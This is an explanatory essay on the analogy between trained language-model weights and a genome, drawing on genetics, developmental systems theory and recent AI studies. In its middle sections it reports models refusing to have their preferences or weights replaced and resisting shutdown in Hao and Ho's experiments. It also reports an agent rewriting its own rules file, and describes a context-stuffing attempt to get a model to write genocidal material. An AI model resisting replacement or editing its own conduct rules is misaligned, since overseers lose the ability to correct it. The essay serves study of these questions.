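# The genome analogy: what trained weights specify about an AI

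## Genes, environments, weights and context

The genome analogy compares the trained weights of an AI language model with an organism's genome, which is all of its DNA. A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and govern how the program continues the text. People who draw the comparison start from the observation that one set of weights produces very different behavior under different instructions, much as one set of genes produces different organisms in different environments. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) matches the weights to DNA, the surrounding instructions and conversation to the environment, and the model's observable behavior to the organism's traits.

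Some biologists and philosophers object to the picture of the genome that the analogy seems to assume. Other critics accept a comparison with genomes but argue that the genome corresponds better to the training procedure than to the trained weights. Understanding either objection requires some background in genetics and machine learning.

### Genotype, phenotype and development

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the words "genotype" and "phenotype" in 1909, after years of work on beans. His beans mostly fertilized themselves, so he could breed "pure lines" whose members resembled one another closely from generation to generation. The beans in a mixed sack varied widely in length. Johannsen found five pure lines among them, each with its own average and spread, and he attributed the differences between the lines to differences in their genes.

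Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) point out in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that Johannsen used "phenotype" more narrowly than biologists do now, to mean the center around which a set of measurements groups. Today the phenotype is an organism's observable traits, such as its size, metabolism and behavior. The genotype is its particular genetic make-up as compared with that of others. Identical twins have the same genotype, though each has its own physical copy of the DNA.

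Development is the process by which genes and other resources build an organism and go on changing it over its life. The embryologist Conrad Waddington wrote in 1942 that between genotype and phenotype "there lies a whole complex of developmental processes". Each stage builds on the results of earlier ones, and the organism's surroundings can change along with it. Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, give the example of young rats. Male sexual development depends partly on how the mother licks the pups' genital area. She licks males and females differently because their urine differs, and that difference results from earlier sexual development. The pup's own development therefore helps cause an influence that it receives from its mother.

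### Blueprint, program and recipe

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) reviews the main metaphors biologists have used to describe what a genome contributes.

The most popular metaphor for the genome is the blueprint. A blueprint is a direct encoding, meaning that each part of it corresponds to a part of the building. It shows the finished object but not how to build it, and its detail leaves little room for variation. Genomes fit badly on all of these counts. They hold too little information to list the number, position and type of every cell, and genetically identical animals differ from one another even when raised in conditions as uniform as a laboratory can make them.

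In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr introduced the metaphor of a program, as did François Jacob and Jacques Monod separately, drawing on their work on gene regulation in bacteria. A program contains steps that lead to an outcome, not a picture of the outcome. This suits an embryo better than a picture would, because the genome's potential is realized only through development. But the word also suggests a list of explicit instructions that run in order, with every detail settled beforehand, and Mitchell and Cheney find neither in the genome. They also warn against confusing two uses of the word. The "genetic program" is supposed to explain the "developmental program", which is the regular sequence of stages visible in an embryo.

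A recipe is looser. It lists ingredients and steps but doesn't have to describe the chemistry and physics that turn them into a cake, and no two cakes come out quite the same. If the genome is like a recipe, much of what shapes the organism lies outside it, in the materials and conditions. Developmental systems theorists go further and hold the parity thesis, the claim that whatever role is said to make genes special, other factors can play it too.

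How readers understand "the weights are the genome" depends on how they picture a genome. Those who think of it as a blueprint will take the sentence to mean that a model's behavior is already specified in its weights, while those who think of it as a recipe will take it to mean nearly the opposite.

### The norm of reaction

One way to avoid the metaphors is to write down only the dependence:

phenotype = *f*(genotype, environment)

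If the genotype is fixed and the environment varies, the formula gives a curve that geneticists call the genotype's norm of reaction. This function maps each environment to the phenotype the genotype produces there.

The idea came from Richard Woltereck, who worked in 1909 with *Daphnia*, small water fleas from German lakes. The females can reproduce without mating, so he had whole lines of genetically identical animals. He raised different strains at different nutrient levels and plotted their relative head height. According to *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, the curves differed from strain to strain, and Woltereck thought animals inherit the curve itself. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* recounts that he reserved the name "norm of reaction" for the full set of curves across all genotypes, and that geneticists began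 to use it for a single genotype's curve in the 1920s.

A norm of reaction can be steep, flat or stepped. *The Use and Abuse of 'Information' in Biology*, by Murillo Pagnotta in The New Atlantis, gives a stepped example. American alligator eggs with the same genotype hatch male or female depending on incubation temperature, and at 86 degrees Fahrenheit all hatch female. Where the curve is flat, biologists call the trait canalized, meaning that development tends to reach the same outcome despite disturbances. One genotype can be plastic for one trait and canalized for another, and Woltereck found traits in his water fleas that shifted with food but not with temperature.

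Such a curve covers only the environments that researchers have tested. A flat stretch between two temperatures is no evidence about temperatures well outside that range.

### Bright rats and dull rats

An experiment on rats provides numbers for the formula. The psychologists Cooper and Zubek (1958) used two lines of rats bred over generations for their performance in mazes, one for few errors ("bright") and the other for many ("dull"). They raised young rats from both lines in either restricted surroundings, with little to explore, or enriched ones, where groups shared a cage with many objects. Then they counted errors on a maze test. For comparison, they used the scores of 11 bright and 11 dull rats that Zubek and a colleague, Hughes, had earlier raised in ordinary laboratory cages. The table gives the mean number of errors, so lower is better.

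| Rearing | Bright line | Dull line | Dull minus bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.7 | 169.5 | −0.2 |
| Normal | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Enriched | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |

In normal cages, rats bred to be dull made 47 more errors on average than rats bred to be bright. The gap disappeared in restricted environments and shrank to 8.5 errors in enriched ones. Cooper and Zubek concluded that the dull rats in enriched environments had become the equals of the bright ones.

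The bright line made 52.7 fewer errors under normal rearing than under restricted rearing, while the dull line made only 5.5 fewer. Moving from normal to enriched rearing reduced the dull line's errors by 44.3 and the bright line's by 5.8. Both genotypes respond to their surroundings, but at different points along the range of rearing conditions.

Gene–environment interaction is the name for this situation: the effect of an environment on a trait depends on the genotype, and the effect of the genotype depends on the environment. The contrast is with the additive case, in which

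*f*(genotype, environment) = baseline + genotype effect + environment effect

Plotted as norms of reaction, the two lines start together, separate, and nearly meet again. If the rats had followed that rule, the lines would be parallel, and the three numbers in the last column of the table would be equal apart from sampling error.

Interaction also means that there is no single answer to how much of the difference in maze learning the genes account for. The last column averages 18.4 errors, but no group of rats in the study showed a gap of that size, and a different choice of cages would have produced a different average.

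The normal group came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons across each row are safer than comparisons down each column, where something other than the cage may have changed between studies. The test may also have affected the result. If even a very able rat makes about 110 errors on these problems, the bright line had almost no room to improve, and its flat response to enrichment would be partly due to the scoring. Even allowing for both problems, the additive rule does not account for why a gap of 47 errors in one kind of cage vanishes in another.

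### How training sets the weights

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, its weights are mostly random numbers and its output is gibberish. The training software then feeds it passages of text. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

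The software next works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The small steps determine where facts and manners end up in the weights, and nobody writes them into particular weights by hand. Developers then usually train the same weights further on examples of good answers, and with rewards for outputs that human raters or automatic checks prefer. The architecture (the layout of the calculations), the starting weights, the learning rule and the objective make up the training procedure, which turns data into trained weights.

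Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, partly because one set serves many users at once and adjusting it for one would change the model for all of them. Answering a question involves no loss calculation or corrective step, so a conversation does not change the weights. Each running use of the weights, such as a single conversation, is called an instance. Developers can resume training, but this produces a new set of weights. Jeong counts the stability of the weights in favor of the analogy, since an organism's DNA does not change in its daily life either.

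### What the context adds

Everything else reaches the model through the context, which is all the text it is given to produce its next output. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the model. It also includes the conversation so far, any documents, the results of web searches or other tools, and sometimes memory files, which are notes that software saved from earlier sessions. If a chatbot mentions a user's dog a week after hearing about it, that is usually because a program has put a note about the dog back into the context.

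Jeong also counts the hardware as part of the environment, including quantization, the practice of storing weights with fewer digits so that they fit on a smaller machine. Calling quantization part of the environment is awkward because it changes the weights themselves.

To produce a token, the model turns the context into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which the weights determine how strongly each number affects the others. At the end stands one score, *z*, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

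P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / (sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*)

The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the context and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. The model's own words therefore become part of the context for what it writes next.

In the notation used for organisms,

probabilities for the next token = *F*(weights, context)

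The likeness to phenotype = *f*(genotype, environment) is real but not very informative, because anything with fixed settings and a changing input has this form, including a thermostat. The notation does suggest a cleaner experiment. A researcher can run the same weights on two contexts that differ by a single word and compare the probabilities directly, whereas Cooper and Zubek could not raise the same rat in two environments.

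### One set of weights, two personas

Suppose a user asks whether the mushrooms in the garden are safe to eat. One company has deployed the model with the system prompt "You are a careful assistant at a poison-control center." Another has deployed the same model with "You are a pirate in a children's game." For simplicity, assume only three tokens could begin the reply: "Please", "Sure" and "Arr". The scores in this example are invented.

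Under the poison-control prompt the scores are 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent. Under the pirate prompt they are 1, 2 and 4, which gives about 4, 11 and 84 percent. The first deployment will most likely open with "Please", which then joins the context and makes a sober warning the likely continuation. The second will most likely open with "Arr" and continue in pirate speech. A model's persona is the character it displays in a given context, so the two deployments have different personas even though all their weights are the same.

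A persona can also change after someone writes it. Jeong describes an AI agent, a model that works through tasks with tools in a repeating loop, whose personality and rules of conduct were in a text file that the agent could edit. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The human operator made two edits and the agent made the other 12, including one that removed the phrase "eager to please" from its own description. This is one anecdote with no comparison case, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens. The mechanism is ordinary, though. The file was part of the model's context, so when the model's output rewrote the file, the new version shaped later output while the weights stayed the same.

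## The view that trained weights are an AI's genome

The agent that edited its own description changed character while its weights stayed the same. Holders of the genome view think that, in language models generally, the weights determine which characters are possible and the character itself forms in a running agent. Some technical work uses the same mapping for narrower purposes that don't require a claim about personality. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) treats a model's weights as its genome and the text they express as its phenotype. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares a model reading a prompt with water fleas of one genotype, which grow defenses only when the environment supplies a cue.

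### Temperament and personality

If a language model's trained weights are like a genome, they supply a temperament, meaning a set of leanings that makes some personalities more likely than others. Identical twins share a genome and still grow into two people with different characters, so the same weights could likewise produce different personalities. People often compare a language model to a brain instead. Because a brain belongs to one person, that comparison suggests that a model has one personality, which an examiner could find by looking closely enough.

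A personality in this sense is more than the persona that a system prompt calls up. An agent acquires one by running long enough to settle into habits that persist and tend to return after a disturbance. A personality also differs from a response to a particular request, since the same personality responds differently to a joke and to a threat.

Proponents borrow a way of making "settle into habits" precise from psychology. They describe a personality as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Take an invented agent with two modes, deferential and blunt. After each exchange it leaves the deferential mode with probability 0.1 and the blunt mode with probability 0.4. Over a long run its share of time in the deferential mode is

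0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 80 percent

A second agent runs on the same weights with different memory files, and its two probabilities are reversed, so it is deferential 20 percent of the time. Either agent could be in either mode in a single exchange, so a long record is needed to tell them apart.

The weights influence all of these probabilities, and the context shifts them, so a change in temperament can have odd effects on behavior. For example, if further training makes a model more eager to please, an agent running on it may become blunter when its user rewards frankness.

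If the state is the agent's entire context, the Markov rule holds exactly, because the next token depends only on the weights and the context. But a context that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state, so the agent can't settle into a pattern of states. Habits appear only when an observer groups contexts into a few modes, and it is an open question whether the modes of real agents follow the Markov rule even roughly.

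### What a test of the model measures

Researchers can detect some character traits in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They average the activations from answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average from answers that don't. The result is a direction, often called a persona vector. They measure the trait in a new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction. Developers can track this measurement during training, and can push the activations along the direction to strengthen the trait or against it to weaken the trait.

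If a model's average reading for "evil" rises after a round of training, the brain picture implies that the model has become somewhat evil, while the genome picture implies that its weights now more readily support personalities that respond harmfully to certain prompts. Similarly, two identical twins might both be upstanding people, although one is ruthless at work and cheats at poker. Neither twin is evil, and it would be even stranger to call their shared genome evil, even if it made the cheating more likely.

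The two readings lead to different follow-up questions. Suppose a test finds harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts, averaged over many long-running agents on the same weights. Every agent might give a harmful answer one time in fifty, or one agent in fifty might do so every time. A developer who wants to prevent harm has to know which is true, because in the second case they need to find the contexts that produce the harmful agent. Most tests cannot distinguish the two cases because their conversations are too short for an agent to settle into consistent behavior.

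Tests of a model's preferences have a similar problem. Developers have asked models which tasks they would rather do, usually under one generic system prompt, and published the answers as the model's preferences. On the genome view, this is like interviewing one quadruplet and reporting the answers for all four. Agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models have reportedly chosen differently from the published preferences, though only anecdotes support this. How much the objection matters depends on the trait. If a model gives the same answer under a thousand different system prompts, testing it under one of them is enough.

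### Jeong's Core and Shells

Jeong gives the most detailed version of this view. In his Four Shell Model, the trained weights are the Core, and everything around them forms layers of shell. Despite the model's name, he describes three shells, two of which divide into parts.

| Layer | What it contains | Biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Trained weights | DNA |
| Hardware Shell | Processor, digits stored per weight, software that runs the model | Cell machinery, such as ribosomes and enzymes |
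| Hard Shell, shared part | Rules for every agent in a system | Regulatory regions that affect all cell types |
| Hard Shell, individual part | One agent's identity instructions | Transcription factor binding sites, which activate different genes in different cell types |
| Soft Shell, initial part | The situation an agent starts in | The environment at birth |
| Soft Shell, accumulated part | Conversation history, memory files, relationships, reputation | None in particular |

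Jeong says that the Core "determines the range of possible behaviors" and the disposition toward particular ones. The outermost shell is the easiest layer to change and can have the largest effect on behavior, so a deeper layer doesn't necessarily have more influence.

In the Hard Shell rows, Jeong's counterparts for the system prompt are transcription factor binding sites and regulatory regions. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. The sites where they bind and the regulatory regions are both stretches of DNA, so they are part of the genome, though his scheme puts the prompt outside the Core. A system prompt is more like the transcription factor, which acts on the sequence from outside. The binding site would then be whatever in the weights makes a model respond to the words "medical assistant" as it does.

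Jeong also gives models genotype names, which describe dispositions he observed under neutral conditions, and phenotype names, which describe what the models did under particular shells. His observations come from a simulated economy in which agents trade and negotiate to survive.

| Model | Genotype name | Phenotype name |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | The Independent Thinker | The Bureaucrat |
| Mistral 7B | The Contextual Chameleon | The Delusional |
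| Claude Haiku | The Balanced Stoic | The Neurotic Poet |
| Gemini Flash | The Glass Cannon | (none) |

EXAONE made independent, self-directed decisions under neutral conditions but followed procedure rigidly under structured instructions. The names "Independent Thinker" and "Bureaucrat" capture that contrast well, but both describe phenotypes, because a neutral condition is still a condition. A model with a plain prompt is in one context, just as a rat in an ordinary laboratory cage is in one environment. The Independent Thinker and the Bureaucrat are two points on EXAONE's norm of reaction, the curve that relates a genotype's environments to the phenotypes it produces in them. The names for Mistral and Haiku fit the word "genotype" better, because "chameleon" describes a steep curve and "stoic" a flat one, and the curve belongs to the genotype.

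Jeong first recorded Mistral's behavior, which swung widely with its assigned role, as a disorder, but he later withdrew the diagnosis. The simulation put the model under stress, with scarce resources and a threat of extinction, much as a treadmill test stresses the heart. A cardiologist who sees an irregular heartbeat during that test doesn't diagnose heart disease from that alone. Jeong also had no baseline for normal behavior in a model, so he could say that one model was more reactive than another but not that either was abnormal.

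His follow-up, *MTI* (2026), measures temperament directly on four axes: reactivity to the environment, compliance with instructions, sociality, and resilience under stress. Among the instruction-tuned models in a set of ten small ones, no correlation between two axes exceeded 0.42 in absolute value, and *MTI* treats the axes as largely independent. Ten models are few for that conclusion, since a measured correlation of 0.42 in a sample of ten is compatible with a true one of about 0.8. The results on RLHF, the stage of training that rewards outputs human raters prefer, are more useful for the genome view. RLHF changed the models' scores and also split single axes into separate components that the model without this training did not show. Such changes would be expected if temperament belongs to the weights, because RLHF changes the weights.

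The same vocabulary can also mean something different. *LLM DNA* uses its title phrase for a short list of numbers that represents how a model behaves. Models that behave alike get similar lists, which are used to trace which models descend from which. The paper claims that this representation has a property called genetic determinism. However, a representation of behavior is closer to a record of the phenotype than to a genotype, and its determinism has no bearing on whether weights fix a personality.

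### Twins, cells and aspens

People usually compare two instances of one model to twins, because the instances run on identical weights, neither has access to the other's conversation, and they can diverge. But instances start out more alike than twins do. Genetically identical animals differ even when they are raised in uniform conditions. Two instances with the same weights and context compute the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and first diverge when random sampling picks different tokens. Every later difference comes from that sampling and from what users and tools add to the context.

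For the common arrangement in which a main agent starts a subagent to do a single job, Jeong prefers a comparison to cells, because one genome gives rise to different cell types. The two agents share weights, but the main agent has lasting files that it can edit, while the subagent has a task description and ends with the task. He cites a subagent that browsed a social network for AI agents and wrote that its curiosity about the posts would survive only in log files. This text shows what the model produces in that context but doesn't establish that it was curious.

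It matters whether instances with the same weights are more like identical twins or cells, because twins are separate organisms with separate interests, while cells belong to one body. A hundred subagents dividing up a task resemble cells, while a chatbot's conversations with different strangers resemble twins. Both may run on the same weights, so knowing the weights isn't enough to decide which comparison is right.

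Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* uses an organism that gives biologists the same difficulty in deciding what counts as an individual. Pando is a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Each trunk is in a sense an individual, since it can be cut down while the others stay standing, but the whole grove is in a sense an individual too. If a cutting were planted in another state, it would be unclear whether it was still Pando.

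Kulveit finds the same uncertainty in AI. The individual might be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and roughly its character through updates. Even a single conversation is not much like a body, because different machines can compute successive replies.

He warns that people who picture an AI as a human individual tend to make two opposite errors. They expect more stability and steadier goals than it has, and they overlook how easily copies could coordinate. For example, it is hard to stage a real fencing match between toothpicks held in your two hands, because whatever moves the right hand has too much information about the left. Instances of one model may be in a similar position, since each can predict the others well without exchanging messages.

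### The argument in steps

The different versions of the view share an argument.

1. The same weights run in every context in which people use a model.
2. The model behaves differently in different contexts.
3. So the weights alone don't fix one behavior. They fix a range of behaviors and which context brings out which.
4. A character is a steady pattern of behavior.
5. So the weights alone don't fix one character either. What has a character is a running agent, made up of weights and context together.

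The claim that weights fix a range of behavior follows from the two facts before it, but it is a weak claim, since it is also true of a thermostat. The harder step is from behavior to character. An honest witness gives different answers to different questions, and this variation isn't evidence of dishonesty. Similarly, a critic can accept that a model's outputs vary enormously with context and still hold that its honesty, loyalties and limits stay the same. To reach their conclusion, supporters of the view need evidence that traits like these vary too.

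Some of the evidence comes from how models learn. To predict how a story continues, a model has to represent what each person in it believes and wants, so Anthropic compares a model trained only to continue text to an author who must understand the characters' psychology. An author's ability to write both a faithful friend and a treacherous one doesn't show which of them the author resembles. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye et al. keep some of a model's weights and remove the rest, without further training, and find that different selections express different personas. They conclude that diverse human-like behaviors are already embedded in the weights. This resembles the way different cell types use different genes from one genome. But choosing which of billions of weights to keep adds information, which may account for part of the persona.

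Developers usually train a model further toward a particular assistant before releasing it, and the argument is weaker for these models. *The Pando Problem* says that the weights behind Anthropic's assistant Claude could also support a sneaky character, whom it names Fraud. Perhaps they could, but the further training changed the weights to make Claude likely and Fraud unlikely. Training the same starting model to produce Fraud would give a second set of weights, and so a second genotype. Two personas under two system prompts clearly show one genotype with two phenotypes, but when the personas come from two rounds of training, they are evidence that the weights hold much of the character.

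The essay *AI identity is not tied to its model* argues that agents take a large part of their values from their context. One of its examples is an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that spent almost all its time spreading hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. A commenter replied that the context had changed which actions made sense but not the model's values. In the commenter's view, training had already made the model inclined to go along with what users seemed to want, and this user seemed to want hadith.

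The commenter then described a case that could distinguish the two explanations. With the help of a less restricted model, he had built up a long context full of antisemitic material, then asked Claude Opus to write a founding document for a future AI that would lead it to commit genocide. Claude Opus refused, although the requested document was the most natural continuation of that context. If agents adopted whatever identity their context implied, it should have complied.

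This is a single case from someone arguing a position, but it is the right sort of test because it sets a trait that training should have fixed against a context that pushes hard the other way. The essay's author conceded that training sets limits but held that there is plenty of room within them. For instance, Claude will support any religion if the context calls for it, and two copies with different religions could come into conflict. By the end, the two of them disagreed mainly about how much room there is. The amount probably differs from trait to trait. Refusing to help with genocide may be canalized, while religious enthusiasm follows the prompt. For canalized traits, it is fair to say that the weights have the character.

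Developmental systems theorists deny that weights or genes fix a range at all, because they think the range depends just as much on everything the weights or genes interact with. Critics who stress that training produces the weights can accept every step of the argument and still deny that the weights are the counterpart of a genome. The argument's starting point would also fail for a model that kept updating its weights while in use, since two agents running on it would soon have different weights.

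### What a shutdown ends

If characters belong to running agents, the word "shutdown" covers several events that are treated as one when weights are compared to a brain. Closing one conversation ends an instance, which usually hasn't had time to develop a personality. Erasing the files of an agent that has worked for months ends a personality, though the same weights still run on thousands of other machines. Deleting every copy of the weights is more like losing a whole genotype, because no new personality of that kind can form afterward.

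In 2025 Anthropic tested how models react to a threat of replacement, in scenarios where the replacement would erase the system's knowledge, goals and behaviors. On the genome view, that is mainly a threat to a personality. Proponents therefore suggest that an agent that resists being switched off might accept gradual change to its behavior, and even to its weights, so developers could correct it without resistance. But an agent that accepts gradual change may accept it from anyone, and the agent that deleted "eager to please" from its own file also changed gradually.

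Replacing an agent's weights while keeping its files has no counterpart in the life of a twin. It would be like giving an adult a new genome overnight and leaving their memories and habits in place. *AI identity is not tied to its model* describes a similar case on Moltbook, where an agent called Pith moved from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, a different company's model. Pith posted that the change was like "waking up in a different body" and that its answers still came, but through different vocal cords. The post is some evidence that files can carry a manner of speaking from one set of weights to another. It is weaker evidence that Pith's values carried over, since a model that reads Pith's files will write as Pith would whether or not it shares Pith's limits.

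Hao and Ho (2026) give a more systematic test in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They told five openly available models that a maintainer wanted to replace one part of their deployment, and asked for approval. Every scenario stated that the replacement would work equally well. Among answers that reached a decision, the models refused to have their preferences replaced in 92 to 100 percent, but refused to have their weights replaced, with all old copies deleted and their preferences kept, in only 38 to 64 percent. The models objected much more often to changing the "personality" than to changing the "genome", as the view would predict.

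The results for memory fit less well. Memory ought to matter a great deal if personality is in the context, but refusals to give up accumulated memories ranged from none in one model to 100 percent in another. One of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, also declined to decide in most cases, reaching a decision in only 9 of 64 trials on replacing the weights and 12 of 64 on replacing the preferences. Each scenario was a single hypothetical question, so no agent had held the preferences it was defending for any length of time.

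Hao and Ho also described an exact copy of the model's deployment, with the same weights, memories, goals and preferences, running elsewhere, and asked whether that copy was the model. The models said yes less than 1 percent of the time. An identical twin would also say no if asked whether their sibling was them. But these models learned from human writing, in which nearly every speaker is one person with one body, and a habit picked up from that writing would produce the same answer.

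A little training changed how far models identified with their weights. Hao and Ho trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated that the model is its weight file and expressed no preferences. Afterward, the copies called the identical deployment "me" in 70 percent of answers. They also approved a shutdown in 74 percent of answers if an identical deployment would take over, and in 18 percent if an unrelated one would. Before the training, the figures were 47 and 58 percent. Because the training altered the weights, a model's account of whether it is its weights depends partly on the weights.

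## Developmental systems theory and the case against the genetic blueprint

According to the genome view, a model's weights fix only a range of possible characters, and each running agent develops one of them. Developmental systems theorists reject this account even for organisms, because they think a whole system of resources constructs an organism and sets the range of what it can become. The theory grew out of laboratory work on animal behavior and a dispute over the word "innate".

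### Lehrman against the innate

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of animal behavior, proposed a test to separate nature from nurture. An experimenter raises an animal with no opportunity to learn some behavior. If the behavior appears anyway, it is innate, and the genes transmit it. If it does not appear, the animal must normally learn it.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. Every behavior has both genetic and non-genetic causes, so some change to the genes would prevent it, and so would some change to the surroundings. Paul Griffiths gives an example of each kind of cause in *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*. Rhesus monkeys raised without company don't show normal sexual behavior as adults, although Lorenz's followers would have called that behavior innate. A rat and a bird that go through identical conditioning learn very different things,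 so genes also affect what an animal learns. Lorenz's test therefore shows only that a behavior can develop without the particular thing the experimenter withheld. In 1965 Lorenz credited Lehrman with correcting his view.

Lehrman also objected to the usual compromise, that heredity interacts with environment. He wrote that the interaction is "between organism and environment", and that the organism is different at each stage of its development. The same event can have different effects at different ages because it acts on whatever the earlier stages have built. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, trace a related idea to the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb, who held that the order in which causes act also matters. Knowing which causes act, and in what amounts, is therefore a limited guide to the result.

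A trait's evolutionary history doesn't settle how it develops either. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but evolution has made normal primate development depend on getting it from food. Griffiths and Hochman use this example and adopt the name "phylogeny fallacy" for the mistake of explaining how a trait develops by saying why it evolved.

### Where the information is

By the 1980s nearly every biologist agreed that genes and environments both matter, yet the picture of genes as a plan for the organism persisted. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), the psychologist Susan Oyama blamed the idea that "some influences are more equal than others", and that information about an organism exists before the interactions in which it appears. She argued instead that this information, like the organism, develops during ontogeny (an individual's development) as genetic and environmental resources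 interact.

Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray made this into a formal argument in 1994. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, they start from the mathematical theory of communication, in which a receiver has information about a source when their states correlate. Everything else the correlation depends on is a channel condition. When a driver starts a car, the turn of the key is the signal, and the spark plugs and ignition coil are channel conditions. A mechanic testing the coil treats it as the source and holds the rest fixed.

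Whether genes or environment predict differences in growth depends on which of them varies. DNA predicts the differences when a breeder raises genetically different animals in constant conditions, and diet predicts them when she raises clones on different diets.

Suppose a plant species has two genotypes, A and B, and grows in wet or dry soil, with all four combinations equally common.

| | Wet soil | Dry soil |
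|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | tall | short |
| Genotype B | short | tall |

Someone who knows only the genotype has only even odds of guessing the height, so the genotype alone carries 0 bits of information about height. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds.) The soil alone also carries 0 bits. But if the soil is always wet, the genotype carries 1 bit, enough to determine the height exactly, and if the genotype is always A, the soil carries 1 bit. So it makes no sense to ask which of the two contains the information for being tall.

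If A were tall and B short in every soil, though, the genotype would carry 1 bit and the soil none. So the argument shows that genes and environments can both be sources of information, but not how much each one carries. That depends on the shapes of the norms of reaction and on how common each genotype and environment is.

Biologists who speak of genetic instructions usually mean more than correlation. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith conceded that malnutrition carries information about a baby's weight, just as a gene for short limbs carries information about limbs. He proposed that genes also have a meaning, the outcome that natural selection favored them for producing. On this view, the hemoglobin gene that spread because it protects against malaria carries information about malaria resistance.

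The reply is that selection has shaped non-genetic resources too. If genes have meaning in Maynard Smith's sense, so do the egg's chemical gradients, which help set out the front and back of the body. Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, accepts this but points out that nearly all of the environment has no such meaning, since things like seasons and ambient temperatures didn't evolve for their effects on embryos. On this account, genes share this kind of meaning with only a few other factors.

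Griffiths thinks genetic determinism is so hard to get rid of because people think of genes as instructions. An instruction to base a term paper on the set texts means the same thing even if most students ignore it. People who think of a gene as an instruction will therefore describe an unexpected outcome as a failure to carry out the instruction.

Biologists also apply the word "instruction" selectively. Some researchers have suggested that children of starving mothers grow less because of a chemical change to their growth genes. Biologists who consider this an adaptation will readily say that the genome contains an instruction to grow slowly if the mother starved. Fruit flies can develop a second thorax after a shock of ether, and the relation between environment and trait (the norm of reaction) has a similar form in both cases, but hardly anyone would say that the fly genome contains an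 instruction about ether. Calling something an instruction implies that it has a correct outcome, which causes in general don't have. If an electrician wires a light switch to an exhaust fan, it becomes a fan switch, and the fan isn't malfunctioning when the switch turns it on.

### Inheriting more than DNA

Parents pass on more than genes, which weakens one argument for giving genes a special place. Griffiths and Gray use "inheritance" for any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps explain why each generation resembles the last. An egg cell supplies membranes that act as templates for new membrane, and chemical marks that regulate genes. Termites get their gut microbes by eating feces. Male scrub jays inherit territories from their fathers. Many eucalypt seeds can't germinate until a bushfire scorches them, and the trees make fires more frequent by scattering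 resinous litter and growing ribbons of bark that carry the flames to new areas.

Critics usually accept that these things affect development but deny that they evolve as genes do. Griffiths and Gray answer by comparing two insects. In blowflies, a change to a single letter of DNA alters an enzyme and makes the fly resistant to certain insecticides. Some aphids inherit bacteria from their mothers that let them feed on plants that would otherwise be poor food. When researchers killed the bacteria with antibiotics, the aphids were stunted and sterile and died early. In both cases, individuals vary, the variation affects survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit it. An aphid line that loses its bacteria can do worse than its competitors even if it is genetically identical to them.

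The aphid case shows that selection can act on an inherited difference outside the aphid's own genes. Stegmann doubts that it generalizes far. Under the strict test, a resource is a replicator only if a change in it passes to later generations and alters their traits, and he thinks most of the resources on the theorists' lists fail. A few pass, including inherited chemical changes that alter the symmetry of flowers.

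Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry raised a different objection, that most non-genetic systems can take only a few states, while DNA and language can take indefinitely many. Griffiths and Gray accept the difference but argue that it belongs to the whole system, because how much a piece of DNA can do depends on what surrounds it. Several three-letter sequences of DNA produce the same amino acid, so there are fewer distinct effects than sequences. A mutation in a many-celled animal can change the layout of the body, which was impossible in its single-celled ancestors.

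### The life cycle as the unit

The jay's territory doesn't fit the usual account of inheritance because it is there whatever the jays do, and it doesn't multiply when they succeed. The relationship between the birds and the place is what recurs. Griffiths and Stotz therefore take the theory's basic unit to be a process, the life cycle, rather than a set of objects. Each cycle begins because an earlier one took place, and it uses whatever it needs, whether or not the parents made it. Griffiths and Gray had compared building a nest, maintaining one from an earlier generation, and living where there are holes in trees. In all three cases a nest is part of how the next bird develops, and that may have an evolutionary explanation.

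This could make the system endless, since almost anything might affect an organism, so the theorists exclude influences that don't recur. An accident that deforms one hermit crab is part of that crab's development, but the supply of discarded shells that hermit crabs live in is part of the lineage's developmental system.

### Seven versions of parity

The parity thesis depends on examples like the crocodile's nest. In mammals, a gene called SRY starts a chain of reactions that makes a fetus male, and in crocodiles a certain range of nest temperatures does much the same. Both work only in the right kind of embryo, and evolution explains why both are reliably present. Yet people readily say that the gene contains an instruction and find it odd to say the same of a warm nest.

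The thesis needs a precise statement before anyone can judge it, and Stegmann distinguishes seven.

| Version | Why genes and other factors are on a par | Stegmann's assessment |
|---|---|---|
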